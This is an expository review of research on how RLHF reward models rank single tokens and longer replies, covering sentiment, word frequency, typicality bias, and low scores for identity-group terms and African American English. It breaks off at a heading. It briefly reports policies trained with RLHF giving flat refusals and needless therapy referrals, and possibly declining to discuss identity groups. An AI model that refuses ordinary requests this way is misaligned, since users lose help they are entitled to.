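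Christian and colleagues note that a positive skew may suit RLHF, which depends most on distinctions among high-scoring responses. A simpler explanation is that few tokens are good answers to this question and most of the vocabulary, such as brackets and word endings, doesn't answer it, so any competent scorer would produce a long upper tail. The two 27-billion-parameter Skywork models have the same developer and base model, and "LOVE" comes first in both, yet their skewness is 0.07 and 0.88. The shape of a distribution is evidently a poor guide to which tokens score highest.

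Christian and colleagues compared the models' whole rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of token pairs that two models rank in the same order minus the share they rank in the opposite order. Tau runs from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. Every pair of models had a positive tau, but the values varied widely. Two other measures of agreement, one of which gives more weight to the top of the list, led to similar results.

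In a related test, the ten models ranked about 7,500 things, people and concepts from Wikipedia as candidates for the greatest ever. The average tau between two models was 0.55, so, ignoring ties, two models put about 78 percent of pairs in the same order on average, compared with 50 percent by chance. Christian and colleagues conclude that developers can't treat reward models with similar training objectives as interchangeable.

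### What makes two models rank alike

Some of the ten models resemble each other more than others do. To find out why, Christian and colleagues borrowed a technique from neuroscience called representational similarity analysis. Ten models make 45 pairs, and each pair has an observed tau. The analysis describes the same pairs by four other similarities and uses regression to test which of them predict tau:

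- base model: 1 if it is the same, otherwise 0
- developer: 1 if it is the same, otherwise 0
- size: 1 / (1 + difference in billions of parameters)
- leaderboard rank: 1 / (1 + difference in rank)

Rank similarity is thus 0.5 for neighbouring models on the leaderboard and 0.09 for models ten places apart.

Each similarity predicted tau when it was the only one in the regression. With all four together, leaderboard rank had almost all of the predictive power (p < .0001). Base model was not significant at the usual .05 threshold (p < .10), and developer and size no longer contributed. Christian and colleagues then added and removed factors one at a time. The best combination was base model (coefficient 0.05) and leaderboard rank (coefficient 0.69), which together accounted for 80 percent of the variation in tau (R² = .80). By these coefficients, moving two models from ten places apart to neighbouring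 places raises their predicted tau by 0.28, and giving them the same base model raises it by 0.05.

In 2026, however, Christian and colleagues cited the 2025 study for a different figure, writing that the choice of base model accounted for over a quarter of the variance (R² = .27). Both figures can be right, because .27 is the result for base model on its own. It includes whatever tends to go along with a shared base model, and on this leaderboard that includes rank. The three highest-ranked models in the study are all based on Gemma 2, and the next six are all based on Llama. In all nine pairs of models within three places of each other, both models come from the same family.

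Once rank is in the regression, it accounts for most of what the two predictors both explain, leaving little for base model. Subtracting .27 from .80 therefore doesn't give rank's share. The data show that sharing a base model is associated with similar token rankings. They provide little evidence that base model matters beyond its connection with leaderboard rank, although Christian and colleagues (2025) concluded that it does.

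There are other reasons not to rely on the .80. Leaderboard rank only records how models did on a benchmark, so it can't cause two models to score tokens alike. Models that are close in rank may also have similar training data or methods, which the regression didn't include. Christian and colleagues find rank's predictive power unsurprising because the benchmark measures how well all the models meet the same standard, but two models can reach the same accuracy with different mistakes.

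The regression may also have included the diagonal of the model-by-model correlation matrix, where each model is compared with itself and tau is 1 by definition. Christian and colleagues write that they flattened the matrix for the regression and do not mention removing the diagonal. Rank similarity is also 1 on the diagonal and never exceeds 0.5 elsewhere, so leaving the diagonal in would have inflated both the R² and the apparent importance of rank.

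The matched pair of GRM models is better evidence of the base model's influence, because the two models share a developer and preference data and are nearly the same size. But this is only one pair, and it drew attention because the two models differed.

### Reward scores and word probabilities

Finding out what a language model would call the greatest thing ever takes less compute if we look at the probabilities it assigns to the first token of its reply, because one pass through the network gives the probability of every token in the vocabulary. Christian and colleagues tried this and found that common words such as "The" and "A" took many of the top places, which they give as a reason to study reward models instead.

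In their appendix, Christian and colleagues ranked the tokens by probability in ten Gemma language models, five pretrained only and five also tuned to follow instructions. "The" came first in four of the five pretrained models, followed by words such as "I", "That" and "Well". "Love" came first in the largest pretrained model and in four of the five instruction-tuned ones. The most probable tokens in the newer instruction-tuned models are thus much like the highest-scoring tokens in the reward models. "God", "Pizza" and "Chocolate" also ranked high in the pretrained models, but not in the instruction-tuned models or the reward models.

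Part of the difference comes from how the two methods treat a token. A language model assigns a probability to the next token of a reply that may continue. "The" has a high probability because many different replies begin with it. The lists for the instruction-tuned models also contain the double asterisk that opens bold text, and fragments such as "Emp" and "Exper", which presumably begin "Empathy" and "Experience". In exhaustive token search, the token is the complete reply, so the reward model scores "The" as a whole answer.

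The lowest-ranked tokens differ as well. The least probable tokens in the largest instruction-tuned Gemma model include "management", "symptoms" and "damage", along with names from computer code. These are improbable replies, but nothing suggests that the model treats them as bad. Slurs and words for violence don't cluster at the bottom the way they do in many of the reward rankings. Any reply that would be out of place gets a very low probability, whereas a reward model can score an offensive reply below an irrelevant one.

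However, the comparison is not quite even, because Christian and colleagues gave the pretrained models a plain text version of the conversation. They acknowledge that other prompts might have produced answers closer to those of the reward models. Their 2026 paper used the probabilities themselves, restricted to selected words, and also found differences in values between Gemma and Llama.

The outcome of RLHF depends on both kinds of ranking. "Love" is already the most likely reply in most of the instruction-tuned models, and it scores at or near the top in the reward models, so RLHF would make this common answer even more common.

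### The objection from one-word answers

Reward models mostly score whole answers, both in training and in RLHF, so a ranking of single tokens might describe how they behave in a situation that rarely arises. Christian and colleagues accepted much of this in 2025, writing that single-token answers strongly limit interpretation.

The objection is weaker because the question calls for a one-word reply. Scores for cut-off sentences swing widely from one word to the next, but "love" is a complete reply. The rankings also make sense near the top, whereas a network with no basis for judging short replies should have ranked them haphazardly. The objection is stronger for the fragments of words and code that make up most of the vocabulary, because these are not complete replies to anything.

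In 2026, Christian and colleagues defended the method on the grounds that an exhaustive search provably finds the highest- and lowest-scoring responses of a given length and needs no random sampling. The results therefore don't depend on settings such as temperature, which controls how varied a language model's output is. This is an advantage over reading samples of a model's text, but it doesn't make the test more realistic.

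They also tested 27 questions that combine three adjectives ("greatest", "best" and "most good"), three endings ("ever", "of all time" and "in the world") and three ways of asking for a single word. Another 27 asked for the worst thing in the same way. Scoring the full vocabularies would have taken about 97 million passes, so they scored lists of 263 and 2,040 words from dictionaries that psychologists use to study values. The differences between Gemma-based and Llama-based models held across the 54 questions, so the findings don't depend on one phrase. All 54 questions ask for one word, so this doesn't show whether the findings hold for longer responses.

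Christian and colleagues' most direct reply is that they found the same qualitative patterns when they searched for high- and low-scoring responses of several tokens. They call this preliminary evidence that the single-token findings extend to longer text. The searches used gradients and could not try every possibility, and in 2025 most of them used a single reward model, GRM-Gemma2-2B. A high score for a long response containing "love" also doesn't show how much that word contributed. Measuring that would require putting different words into the same ordinary answer and comparing the scores.

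## Sentiment, question framing and word frequency in the rankings

The two ends of a ranking contain only a few dozen of a reward model's tokens. In 2025, Christian and colleagues tested whether a word's emotional tone and its frequency in English predict its score, to find out what raises or lowers scores more generally. They also changed the question to ask for the worst thing ever. They used the same ten reward models, and each token was again the whole reply.

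### Emotional tone

Psychologists often measure sentiment, the emotional tone of words, with lists compiled by experts. Christian and colleagues used BING, which labels each word as positive or negative, and AFINN-111, which rates each word from −5 (most negative) to 5 (most positive). These lists contain ordinary words, so the analysis leaves out the code fragments and word endings that make up much of a model's vocabulary.

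On both lists, positive words scored higher than negative ones as answers to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", as one would expect. For each reward model, Christian and colleagues then fitted one straight line to the scores of the positive words and another to the scores of the negative words. The slope of each line is the number of points the score rises for each extra point of sentiment. For example, if words with a sentiment of 4 score 3 points higher than words with a sentiment of 2, the slope is 1.5.

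The slope was steeper for positive words in eight of the ten models, and the average difference was statistically significant (t(9) = 2.6, p < .05). The scores of positive words were also more spread out. Christian and colleagues conclude that the reward models are more sensitive to differences among positive words than among negative ones.

The question itself could produce this result. Some positive words are much better answers than others to a question about the greatest thing ever, but "nuisance" and "catastrophe" are both wrong, so there is little reason for their scores to differ. The test also treats the ten models as independent, although several share a developer or a base model. Christian and colleagues don't mention putting the scores on a common scale before averaging the slopes. Without a common scale, a few models would dominate the average, because the spread of scores differs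 so much between models.

### Asking for the worst thing

Replacing "greatest" with "best" changed little. The two sets of scores were highly correlated in all ten models, and the slope was steeper for positive words in nine of them.

When the question used "worst", negative words scored higher than positive ones. Most tokens still scored low, with a long tail of high scores. The slope was now steeper for negative words on average, but only five of the ten models showed this, no more than expected by chance. The models clearly respond to the change of question, but there is only weak evidence that they then distinguish more finely among negative words.

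Christian and colleagues compare this result to a framing effect in people. In their example, based on work by the psychologists Shafir, Simonson and Tversky, one holiday has many attractions and many drawbacks, and another is unremarkable in both respects. People tend to pick the first holiday both when they have to choose one and when they have to cancel one. These answers are inconsistent, because cancelling one of two holidays means keeping the other. But "best" and "worst" aren't equivalent questions, and a reward model should score "war" higher as an answer to the second. The experiment measured how scores depend on sentiment under different questions, and didn't test whether a reward model's scores are inconsistent when the same choice is worded differently.

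### Tokens that suit both questions

If scores on the "worst" question were the exact reverse of scores on the "best" question, the two scores would add up to the same number for every token, and a plot of one against the other would be a straight line sloping downward.

The plot looks more like a funnel. Many tokens score badly on both questions, others score well on only one, and a few, including "depends", "impossible" and "sonder", score well on both.

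Christian and colleagues also ranked the tokens that the Gemma and Llama vocabularies share by the difference between the two scores and by their sum. Tokens that suit only one of the questions are at the ends of the difference ranking. In most models, the "best" end has words like "joy", "happiness" and "love", although GRM-Llama3-8B has "pizza" in the first two places, with "bacon" and "tacos" not far below. The "worst" end has words like "war", "murder" and "abuse", and "cancer" comes last in three models. We would expect this pattern if the scores reflect what the words mean.

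The sum picks out tokens that suit both questions. In nine of the ten models, the top token by this measure is a comment on the question, such as "subjective", "disputed", "Impossible" or "Depends". The exception is again GRM-Llama3-8B, which has "EXISTS" first, "Belgium" fifth and the name "Denise" fourteenth. But a very high score on one question can make up for a mediocre score on the other, which is probably why "LOVE" is second in one of the Skywork models.

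Code fragments, slurs and some words for sexual violence have the lowest combined scores across the "greatest thing" and "worst thing" questions. In GRM-Gemma2-2B, a word for rape has one of the lowest scores as the greatest thing ever. Its combined score is also among the lowest, so it can't have scored well as the worst thing. Rape would be a reasonable answer to that question, so the model seems to penalize the word itself as well as the act it names.

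A rough way to describe all this is that a score has two parts:

score for "best" = acceptability as a reply + positive tone

score for "worst" = acceptability as a reply − positive tone

Adding a token's scores on the two opposite questions cancels out tone, and subtracting one from the other cancels out acceptability. A bracket has no tone and is not an acceptable reply, so it scores badly on both questions. "Depends" has no strong tone either, but it is an acceptable reply to both. A token may rank at the bottom for one question because it stands for something the reward model scores as bad, or just because it is an unacceptable reply. Asking the opposite question helps distinguish these cases.

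Reward models can penalize hedging, despite the ranking of "depends". *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on questions with known answers. When the correct answer opened with a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure", the models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one fell by 22.6 percent on average. All five models also preferred a wrong answer without the hedge to the same answer with it. None of the five was among the ten models in the 2025 study, which may explain some of the difference, but the kind of question probably matters too, because a question about the best thing ever has no known answer.

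### Would it help to ask which response is worse?

Developers usually ask people which of two responses is better. Based on the slopes, Christian and colleagues suggest that this practice may make reward models more sensitive to differences among positive responses, and so less able to steer a policy away from harmful ones.

The experiment gives little support for this, because it varied the user's question to the reward model and not the instructions to the people who supplied the training data. The same trained models gave higher scores to negative words when the question called for them. The training formula uses only which response won, so "A is better" and "B is worse" produce the same loss. Asking people for the worse response would change the reward model only if it changed which response won. The holiday example suggests that it sometimes would, but the 2025 study didn't compare the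 two instructions.

In similar earlier work for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic researchers asked crowdworkers to provoke harmful behaviour from a chatbot and choose the more harmful of two responses. They collected about 44,000 of these comparisons. Many of the policies from an early round of training gave the same exaggerated responses to anything remotely sensitive, such as telling users to seek therapy if they expressed any displeasure.

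The researchers concluded that the models had learned from the data what not to do, but not what a good response to a harmful request looks like. A flat refusal was enough to get a very good score. The researchers planned to ask for the best response in future and recommended that others do the same.

This did not isolate the effect of the wording either, because each conversation continued from the response the crowdworker had chosen. Choosing the more harmful response therefore made the later conversation more harmful too, and the training data contained few examples of a conversation recovering after a bad start. Still, the experience is evidence against the idea that asking for the worse response would make a reward model more useful for safety.

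It is also unclear how much fine distinctions among harmful responses would help, since the order among the lowest scores usually has little effect on the policy. Scoring harmful responses below harmless ones matters more. The order among harmful responses could matter on a prompt where nearly everything the policy writes is harmful, because training then compares mostly harmful responses with each other.

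### Common words

Christian and colleagues found that most reward models give higher scores to common words. They took word frequencies from a reference work based on the British National Corpus, a large collection of written and spoken English, and used regression to relate the logarithm of each word's frequency to its score.

Positive words tend to be more common than negative ones, so a reward model that favours positive words will also appear to favour common ones. Christian and colleagues therefore repeated the regression with each word's sentiment included. The table shows how many of the ten models had a significant positive slope for frequency (p < .05).

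| Question | Frequency alone | With sentiment included |
|---|---|---|
| Best thing ever | 10 | 2 |
| Greatest thing ever | 8 | 5 |
| Worst thing ever | 7 | 8 |

The drop from ten models to two for "best" suggests that sentiment explained much of the apparent preference for common words. With "worst", negative words score higher and are less common, which can instead hide a preference for common words until the regression accounts for sentiment.

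The second column still has more positive results than chance would produce. If frequency had no effect, about one test in 40 would give a significant positive slope, but 15 of the 30 did. The tests aren't independent, because they use the same ten models and include two nearly identical questions. Such counts are also fragile, since they differ between "best" (two models) and "greatest" (five) even though the scores for those two questions agree closely. If the second regression used only words with a sentiment rating, the smaller sample could have made some real effects non-significant.

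The evidence therefore suggests that many of these models prefer common words, most consistently when the question is about the worst thing. The counts don't show how large this preference is. There are also clear exceptions, such as "felicity" and "sonder", which are among the highest-scoring tokens in GRM-Gemma2-2B.

Christian and colleagues liken this preference to the mere-exposure effect, in which people come to like things more as they encounter them more often. But they measured only a correlation between scores and word counts. Showing an effect of exposure would require training otherwise identical models on text that contained a word more or less often. Common words may also be better answers, since a person who casually asks for a one-word reply will probably be happier with "war" than with an obscure synonym.

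Christian and colleagues suspect that reward models inherit their preference for common words from their base models, which learned to predict such words. Alternatively, the people who compare responses may prefer familiar text, and reward models may learn this from their choices.

### Familiar text in preference data

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call this second possibility typicality bias. They measure how typical a response is by the probability a base model gives it, since a base model has learned what text usually looks like.

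The main test used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. It compared 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. The measure of how typical a response was was its average log probability per token under two large base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these pairs tested whether the more typical response was more likely to have the higher helpfulness rating.

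The more typical response was more likely to win under both base models. The weight on typicality, α, was 0.57 with Llama and 0.65 with GLM, each with a standard error of about 0.07. Each additional standard deviation of difference in typicality raised the odds of the more typical response winning by 42 to 47 percent. With all 28,283 pairs and an adjustment for correctness, α was 0.46 with Llama and 0.49 with GLM.

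This is good evidence that people rated more typical responses higher in this dataset. It is weaker evidence of a bias, because one of two equally correct responses may be clearer, better organised or free of grammatical mistakes, and a base model will often assign a higher probability to that response. Some of the preference for typical text could therefore be a preference for good writing.

A second test has the same problem. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang and colleagues took 2,500 pairs from each of four preference datasets and checked how often five smaller base models gave the preferred response a higher probability. They report agreement 4 to 12 percentage points above the 50 percent expected by chance, although their chart shows values from 51.6 to 61.7 percent. Agreement was lowest on OpenAI's dataset of human-judged summaries. GPT-4 supplied the judgments in one of the other datasets,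 so not all of the agreement reflects human taste.

Neither test examined a reward model's scores. Fein and colleagues did, but asked a narrower question. They had five reward models score 4,800 responses and compared the scores with how much more probable each response was under one language model than under a group of others. This comparison largely removes how typical a response is in general and leaves how well it fits one model's style. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in size, though some reached 0.2 to 0.4. Some styles raised the score and others lowered it. These results show that familiarity with particular models' styles can affect scores, but not that reward models favour typical text in general.

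If reward models do learn a typicality bias, the optimal-policy formula shows what RLHF would do with it. Suppose the reward consists of a response's true quality plus α times the logarithm of its probability under the starting model, q(y):

r(y) = quality(y) + α × log q(y)

The formula multiplies q(y) by e^(β × r(y)), where β is the inverse of the KL penalty's weight. The typicality term contributes a factor of q(y)^(αβ), so the policy's probability for the response is proportional to

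q(y)^(1 + αβ) × e^(β × quality(y)).

An exponent above 1 shifts probability from unlikely responses to likely ones, even if they are equally good. For example, if three equally good one-word answers start with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent, an α of 0.57 raises the most common answer to 59 percent when β is 1 and to 86 percent when β is 5. The policy ends up giving the same answer most of the time, a loss of variety that researchers call mode collapse.

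For longer responses, the estimate of 0.57 can't be used directly in this formula. It applies to the average log probability per token, but the formula uses the log probability of the whole response, which is 100 times as large for a 100-token response. The matching α is about 0.0057, so with a β of 1 the exponent is barely above 1. β would have to be 100 to produce the exponent of 1.57 in the first example. Whether typicality bias of the measured size causes serious mode collapse in ordinary answers therefore depends heavily on the strength of the penalty.

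There is separate evidence that variety falls at this stage of training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example answers, preserved diversity and training on preferences reduced it. After preference training, all of a model's sampled answers had essentially the same meaning for 40 to 79 percent of the questions in the TruthfulQA benchmark. Typicality bias and other features of a reward model could both contribute to this. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) points out that developers don't train reward models to recognise when several responses are equally good. Any small difference between their scores, whatever its source, will then favour one of them during RLHF.

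Zhang and colleagues also propose a remedy that needs no retraining, called verbalized sampling. Instead of asking a chatbot for one joke about coffee, the user asks for five, with a probability for each. In creative writing, this method made responses 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct requests did and recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity, so much of the variety must have survived training. The improvement doesn't explain why direct requests produced so little variety, because the method could work whether the cause was people's taste for familiar text or something else in the training.

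## Human rankings and the low scores of identity-group terms

To see whether reward models' rankings match what people value, Christian and colleagues compared the same ten models' rankings with those from EloEverything, a website where volunteers rank things, people and concepts from Wikipedia. Volunteers see two items with pictures, such as "Bike lane" and "Sliced bread", and choose which one they rank higher. The site combines these choices into a single ranking with the Elo system, which chess organisations use to rate players. By 10 January 2025, 12,515 users had made about 1.8 million choices among some 7,500 items.

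Most item names are longer than one token, so Christian and colleagues had the reward models score each full name as a reply. They also changed the question to "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?" and ranked the items by score within each model.

### Agreement between models and people

The average Kendall's tau between a model's ranking and the human one was 0.29, with a range from 0.22 to 0.39. The average between two models was 0.55. Ignoring ties, these averages mean that a model's ranking and the human one put about 65 percent of pairs in the same order, while two models' rankings did so for about 78 percent. Even so, while five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, the top response was "Sports bra" for GRM-Llama3-8B and the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* for ArmoRM.

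It is hard to say whether 0.29 is low, because the site's data don't show which user made which choice, so nobody can work out how well one person's ranking would match everyone else's. The ratings also vary in reliability. The average item appears in 479 comparisons, but "Evolution" appears in 3,195 and the rapper Mac Miller in only six. A rating based on six comparisons depends largely on chance, and such errors lower the measured agreement with every model.

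Tau was 0.19 among the 100 items that people ranked highest and 0.08 among the 100 they ranked lowest. Christian and colleagues take this as further evidence that reward models distinguish better among good things than among bad ones. But the difference is small for samples of this size. Tau between two unrelated rankings of 100 items has a standard deviation of about 0.07, so 0.08 is barely distinguishable from no agreement, and 0.19 isn't far above 0.08. The models may again order the bad things poorly because the question asked for the greatest thing. For example, people ranked "The Holocaust" last, but most models ranked it considerably higher.

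The largest disagreements are more informative. People ranked some items, shown here with ranks rounded to whole numbers, far higher than the models did.

| Item | Rank among people | Average rank among models |
|---|---|---|
| Universe | 1 | 320 |
| Gravity | 7 | 320 |
| Breathing | 17 | 321 |
| Human sexual activity | 45 | 5,913 |
| Technology | 48 | 634 |
| Sex | 70 | 2,023 |
| Electronics | 78 | 3,966 |
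| Computer | 96 | 1,353 |
| Black people | 203 | 6,591 |

A rank of 320 is still in the top 5 percent, so the models rank "Universe" and "Gravity" fairly high. Christian and colleagues suggest that reward models learn about value only from text and so miss things that matter to people with bodies. The site's question may also explain part of the gap. Someone who ranks gravity above chocolate may be judging its importance, since life couldn't exist without it, whereas a question about the greatest thing ever invites praise.

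The gap for "Black people" is much larger. People put the item in the top 3 percent, and the models put it in the bottom eighth. Some of the gap could come from the human rankings. The volunteers aren't a representative sample, and a visitor who has to choose between "Black people" and "Sliced bread" may feel that picking the bread would be an insult. That reluctance would raise the human rank of any group of people, but it wouldn't explain why the models rank the item below most of the other 7,500.

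### The explanation from rejected examples

The single-token rankings show the same tendency. GRM-Llama3.2-3B gives "homosexuals" the second-lowest score of some 128,000 tokens as an answer to what the greatest thing ever is, and "blacks" is among the 22 lowest-scoring tokens in GRM-Gemma2-2B. Christian and colleagues think this is probably because names of identity groups appear disproportionately in the preference data's unsafe or rejected responses, so the reward model learns to lower the score whenever such a name appears.

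Hate-speech classifiers are known to have a similar problem. Words such as "Muslim" and "mosque" appeared often in hateful training examples and seldom in neutral or friendly ones, and the classifiers then flagged harmless sentences that contained them. Christian and colleagues cite several studies of this problem, including *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2018).

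Reward model training uses only the difference between the two responses in a pair, so a group's name gives neither response an advantage if both include it. For this explanation to hold, the name must appear more often in rejected responses than in chosen ones, not just frequently in hostile prompts. This could easily happen when a user asks for an insulting joke, one response tells it, and the other declines without naming anyone.

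As an invented example, suppose that when only one response in a pair names a group, that response wins 20 percent of the time, and that the responses don't differ in any other relevant way. The Bradley–Terry formula fits these choices best if the name lowers the score by 1.39 points, since sigmoid(−1.39) ≈ 0.2. With β = 1, RLHF would then cut the odds of a response that names the group, relative to an equally good one that doesn't, to a quarter of what they were. The penalty would apply to history lessons as well as jokes, unless the model also learned from the training data to tell them apart.

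Christian and colleagues did not examine the preference data, and they note that poor documentation makes it hard to trace a reward model's behaviour to particular development choices. Taboo words are absent from the bottom of the Gemma language models' probability rankings, but this is only weak evidence that the pattern arises after pretraining, because those rankings measure how likely a reply is, not how bad it is.

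### A bad thing or an unsuitable answer

A group's name could score low because the reward model treats the group as bad, or because it treats the name as an unsuitable answer to almost any question. The name's score as an answer to a question about the worst thing ever helps distinguish these explanations. That score should be high if the model treats the group as bad, but low again if it treats the name as an unsuitable answer.

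Most of the evidence fits the explanation that identity-group terms score low because they are unsuitable answers, whether the prompt asks for the best thing or the worst. In GRM-Gemma2-2B, "Jews" has the lowest combined score for "best" and "worst" of all the tokens that the Gemma and Llama vocabularies share. With this model, gradient searches for two-token replies also found low-scoring replies containing "Jews" for both the greatest thing and the worst. In GRM-Llama3.2-3B, the token with the lowest combined score is "homosexual". When tokens are ranked by their "best" score minus their "worst" score, words like "war" come last, and no model's twenty lowest tokens include the name of an identity group.

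The pattern also extends beyond minorities, at least in GRM-Gemma2-2B. Its twenty lowest combined scores include "Whites" and "Germans" as well as "Blacks", "Asians", "Hispanics", "Arabs" and "Africans". In GRM-Llama3.2-3B, the twenty lowest include "Muslims", "Mexicans", "lesbians" and "gays", and the only comparable group outside these minorities is "Republicans". These lists don't show how much higher a word like "Christians" might score, and a model could still rate a group as mildly bad without its name falling in the bottom twenty of the "best minus worst" ranking.

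Low scores on both questions may be partly correct. Calling Jews the worst thing ever is antisemitic, and a reward model should score that reply very low. Calling any ethnic group the greatest thing ever is at least strange. It is less clear why "blacks" should score below nearly every bracket and code fragment in Gemma's vocabulary as an answer to "greatest". A better test would ask questions to which a group is the right answer, such as who celebrates Passover. If "Jews" scored well there, the low scores would depend on the question, but if it scored below the name of an unrelated group, the model would be penalising the word itself.

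Christian and colleagues asked only for the greatest thing in the EloEverything comparison, so none of this settles the case of "Black people" there. Scoring the same items as answers to a prompt asking for the worst thing ever would take about 75,000 passes through the reward models, far fewer than the token search needed.

The two kinds of low score would do different damage in RLHF. If the reward model treats a group as bad, a policy trained against it would learn to favour responses that disparage the group or serve its members worse. If the group's name is only an unsuitable answer, the policy would learn to avoid the name, and might leave the group out of an answer where it belongs or decline to discuss it. Christian and colleagues call this linguistic erasure. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), an audit of how language models respond to signals of identity, found that requests for clarification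 in place of an answer were concentrated in prompts with an explicit identity. The audit didn't trace this behaviour to a reward model.

Preference data could help decide between the explanations. Researchers could count how often only one response in a pair names a given group and how often that response loses, then separate the responses that insult the group from those that merely mention it. If neutral mentions lose as often as insults, a reward model trained on the data would learn to penalize any mention of the group. It would learn to favor hostility toward the group if friendly mentions lose to hostile ones. These counts would not prove the cause, because responses that name groups may differ from the others in length, tone or subject. Training the same base model on different data and seeing whether the scores change would provide stronger evidence.

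### The same prefixes under different training data

Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*. They trained reward models from seven base models. In one test, they added "I am a woman." or "I am a man." to the start of responses, and in another they added "I am black.", "I am white." or "I am hispanic." Their reward models compared two responses to pick the better one, instead of scoring each separately.

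Some of the training data came from Reddit, where the comment with more upvotes in each pair counted as better. After training on a legal advice forum, a model based on Llama 2 7B preferred a response with "I am a woman." added to the start over the same response without it 98.8 percent of the time. It preferred "I am black." to "I am white." 79 percent of the time. These figures measure how consistent the bias was, not how strong, because the responses were otherwise the same and even a tiny preference could decide every comparison.

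A second test measured the strength of this effect by adding the statements to the start of responses that differed in quality. Without them, the model picked the better response 79 percent of the time. Adding "I am a woman." to only the worse response lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points, and adding "I am black." lowered it by 15, so the statements could outweigh a difference in quality.

The direction of the bias depended on the data. Models trained on Reddit comments generally scored responses prefixed with "I am black." highest, followed by "I am hispanic.", "I am white.", and no prefix. Training on Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless chatbots roughly reversed this order, with no prefix and "I am white." at the top and "I am black." at the bottom, although these results were noisier. Kumar and colleagues also asked the base models directly which response was better, before any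 preference training. The base models' preferences differed, but they became similar after training on the Reddit data. This is good evidence that preference data can create a bias for or against a group, whatever the base model.

The evidence from the prefixes is weaker support for the idea that training for harmlessness causes the low scores. A chatbot that says "I am black." is making a false statement about itself, which has little in common with naming a group in an answer. The falsehood can't explain why "I am white." did better, but it makes the comparison with single tokens less direct. The gender prefixes also affected accuracy much less after training on the harmlessness part of Anthropic's data than after training on the whole dataset. If harmlessness training were the main source of such biases, one would expect a larger effect after training on the harmlessness part alone.

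Kumar and colleagues also tested a remedy. They made three copies of each training pair, added randomly chosen prefixes to the responses, and kept the original preference labels. A model trained on this larger dataset lost much less accuracy when they added prefixes, and its accuracy on pairs without prefixes barely changed. Training with racial prefixes also reduced the effect of gender prefixes, though by less than training with gender prefixes did. A similar remedy for group names would need training pairs in which good responses mention the groups as often as bad ones do.

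### African American English

Reward models can also treat groups differently when no group is named. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American English. They removed the programming questions from RewardBench, which left 1,843 pairs, and used rules to translate the prompts and responses into the dialect. For example, "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

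All 17 models were less accurate on the translated pairs, by an average of 4 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. In the iPhone example, one model scored the refusal higher in mainstream English but scored the response that gave away the PIN higher in African American English. Mire and colleagues suggest that the dialect's rarity in preference data explains part of the drop.

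They then kept the prompt in African American English and compared replies in the same dialect with their mainstream English versions. Every model gave the mainstream replies a higher average score, by 0.34 to 0.85 standard deviations. RLHF also compares different replies to the same prompt, so a policy trained against these models would have an incentive to answer in mainstream English. This may not bother speakers of the dialect, who in a study cited by Mire and colleagues rated a chatbot that used African American English as less trustworthy than one that used mainstream English.

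The translation rules could explain some of these effects. People who checked the pronunciation-based spellings rated them only about 3 out of 5 for naturalness, so the reward models may have penalised awkward text. On 2,365 pairs that people had written or translated themselves, the preference for mainstream English largely disappeared. Six models favoured mainstream English, nine favoured African American English, and two showed no significant preference. But this test was unusual too, because most of the texts were social media posts and the models scored them without a prompt.

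*The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) applied the single-token method to the same subject. Ten reward models scored single tokens as answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. Tokens that appeared only in dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored an average of 0.55 points higher than tokens that appeared only in standard English texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". Elle also gave the models whole reasoning problems in either dialect, each followed by the same correct answer. The models scored standard English higher on algorithm problems and African American English higher on logic and planning problems, but the differences were small.

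Elle concludes that reward models can treat isolated tokens and whole texts differently, which is a reason not to infer a bias about a group's language from a token ranking. But both halves of the comparison are somewhat flawed. "Lil" and "Calculate" differ in more than dialect, and neither is much of an answer to the question. In the reasoning test, the dialect of the prompt changed while the answer stayed the same, and a difference in score between two prompts does not necessarily affect RLHF.

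### Opinions and stereotypes

*Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) compared average scores for different demographic groups in eight leading reward models and found statistically significant differences in all of them. ArmoRM, one of the ten models in the token study, had one of the smaller gaps. The differences could still be small, because even a small difference can be statistically significant in a large enough sample.

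Researchers can also test whose opinions a reward model's scores resemble. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) had seven reward models score each possible answer to multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys. Exponentiating the scores and dividing each result by the sum of the results gives percentages, which can be compared with the percentage of people in a group who gave each answer.

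The models' answers were closest to those of people from the American South and people with less formal education. The ranking of groups was fairly similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. It was much more consistent for income (0.91) than for ethnicity (0.3). The method may favour groups whose members are evenly divided. If a model gives all the answers nearly the same score, the percentages come out nearly equal, and the model will seem to agree most with those groups.

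Elle's test of stereotypes comes closer to testing whether reward models treat groups as bad. The models scored three continuations of a sentence about a member of some group: one that fit a stereotype, one that went against it and one that was unrelated. UltraRM preferred the stereotyped continuation for every group, but most models showed no clear preference between the stereotype and its opposite. Several often preferred the unrelated continuation, so they may have been too weak for the test to reveal much about their values. Elle collected most of these data in 2024, and none of the seven models was in the token study.

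Elle also tried to change the models' opinions by telling them to answer as a member of a particular group or by adding a short description of such a person to the prompt. The effects were small, and most models matched the group's answers better without either addition.

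## Extreme responses in longer text and in judge models

A program can score all 256,000 tokens in Gemma's vocabulary as one-token replies, but there are about 65 billion possible replies of two tokens and 17 quadrillion of three. At a million replies per second, scoring them all would take about 18 hours for two tokens and more than 500 years for three. Researchers therefore have to search for extreme responses of ordinary length, and a search can miss the most extreme ones.

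### Searching with gradients

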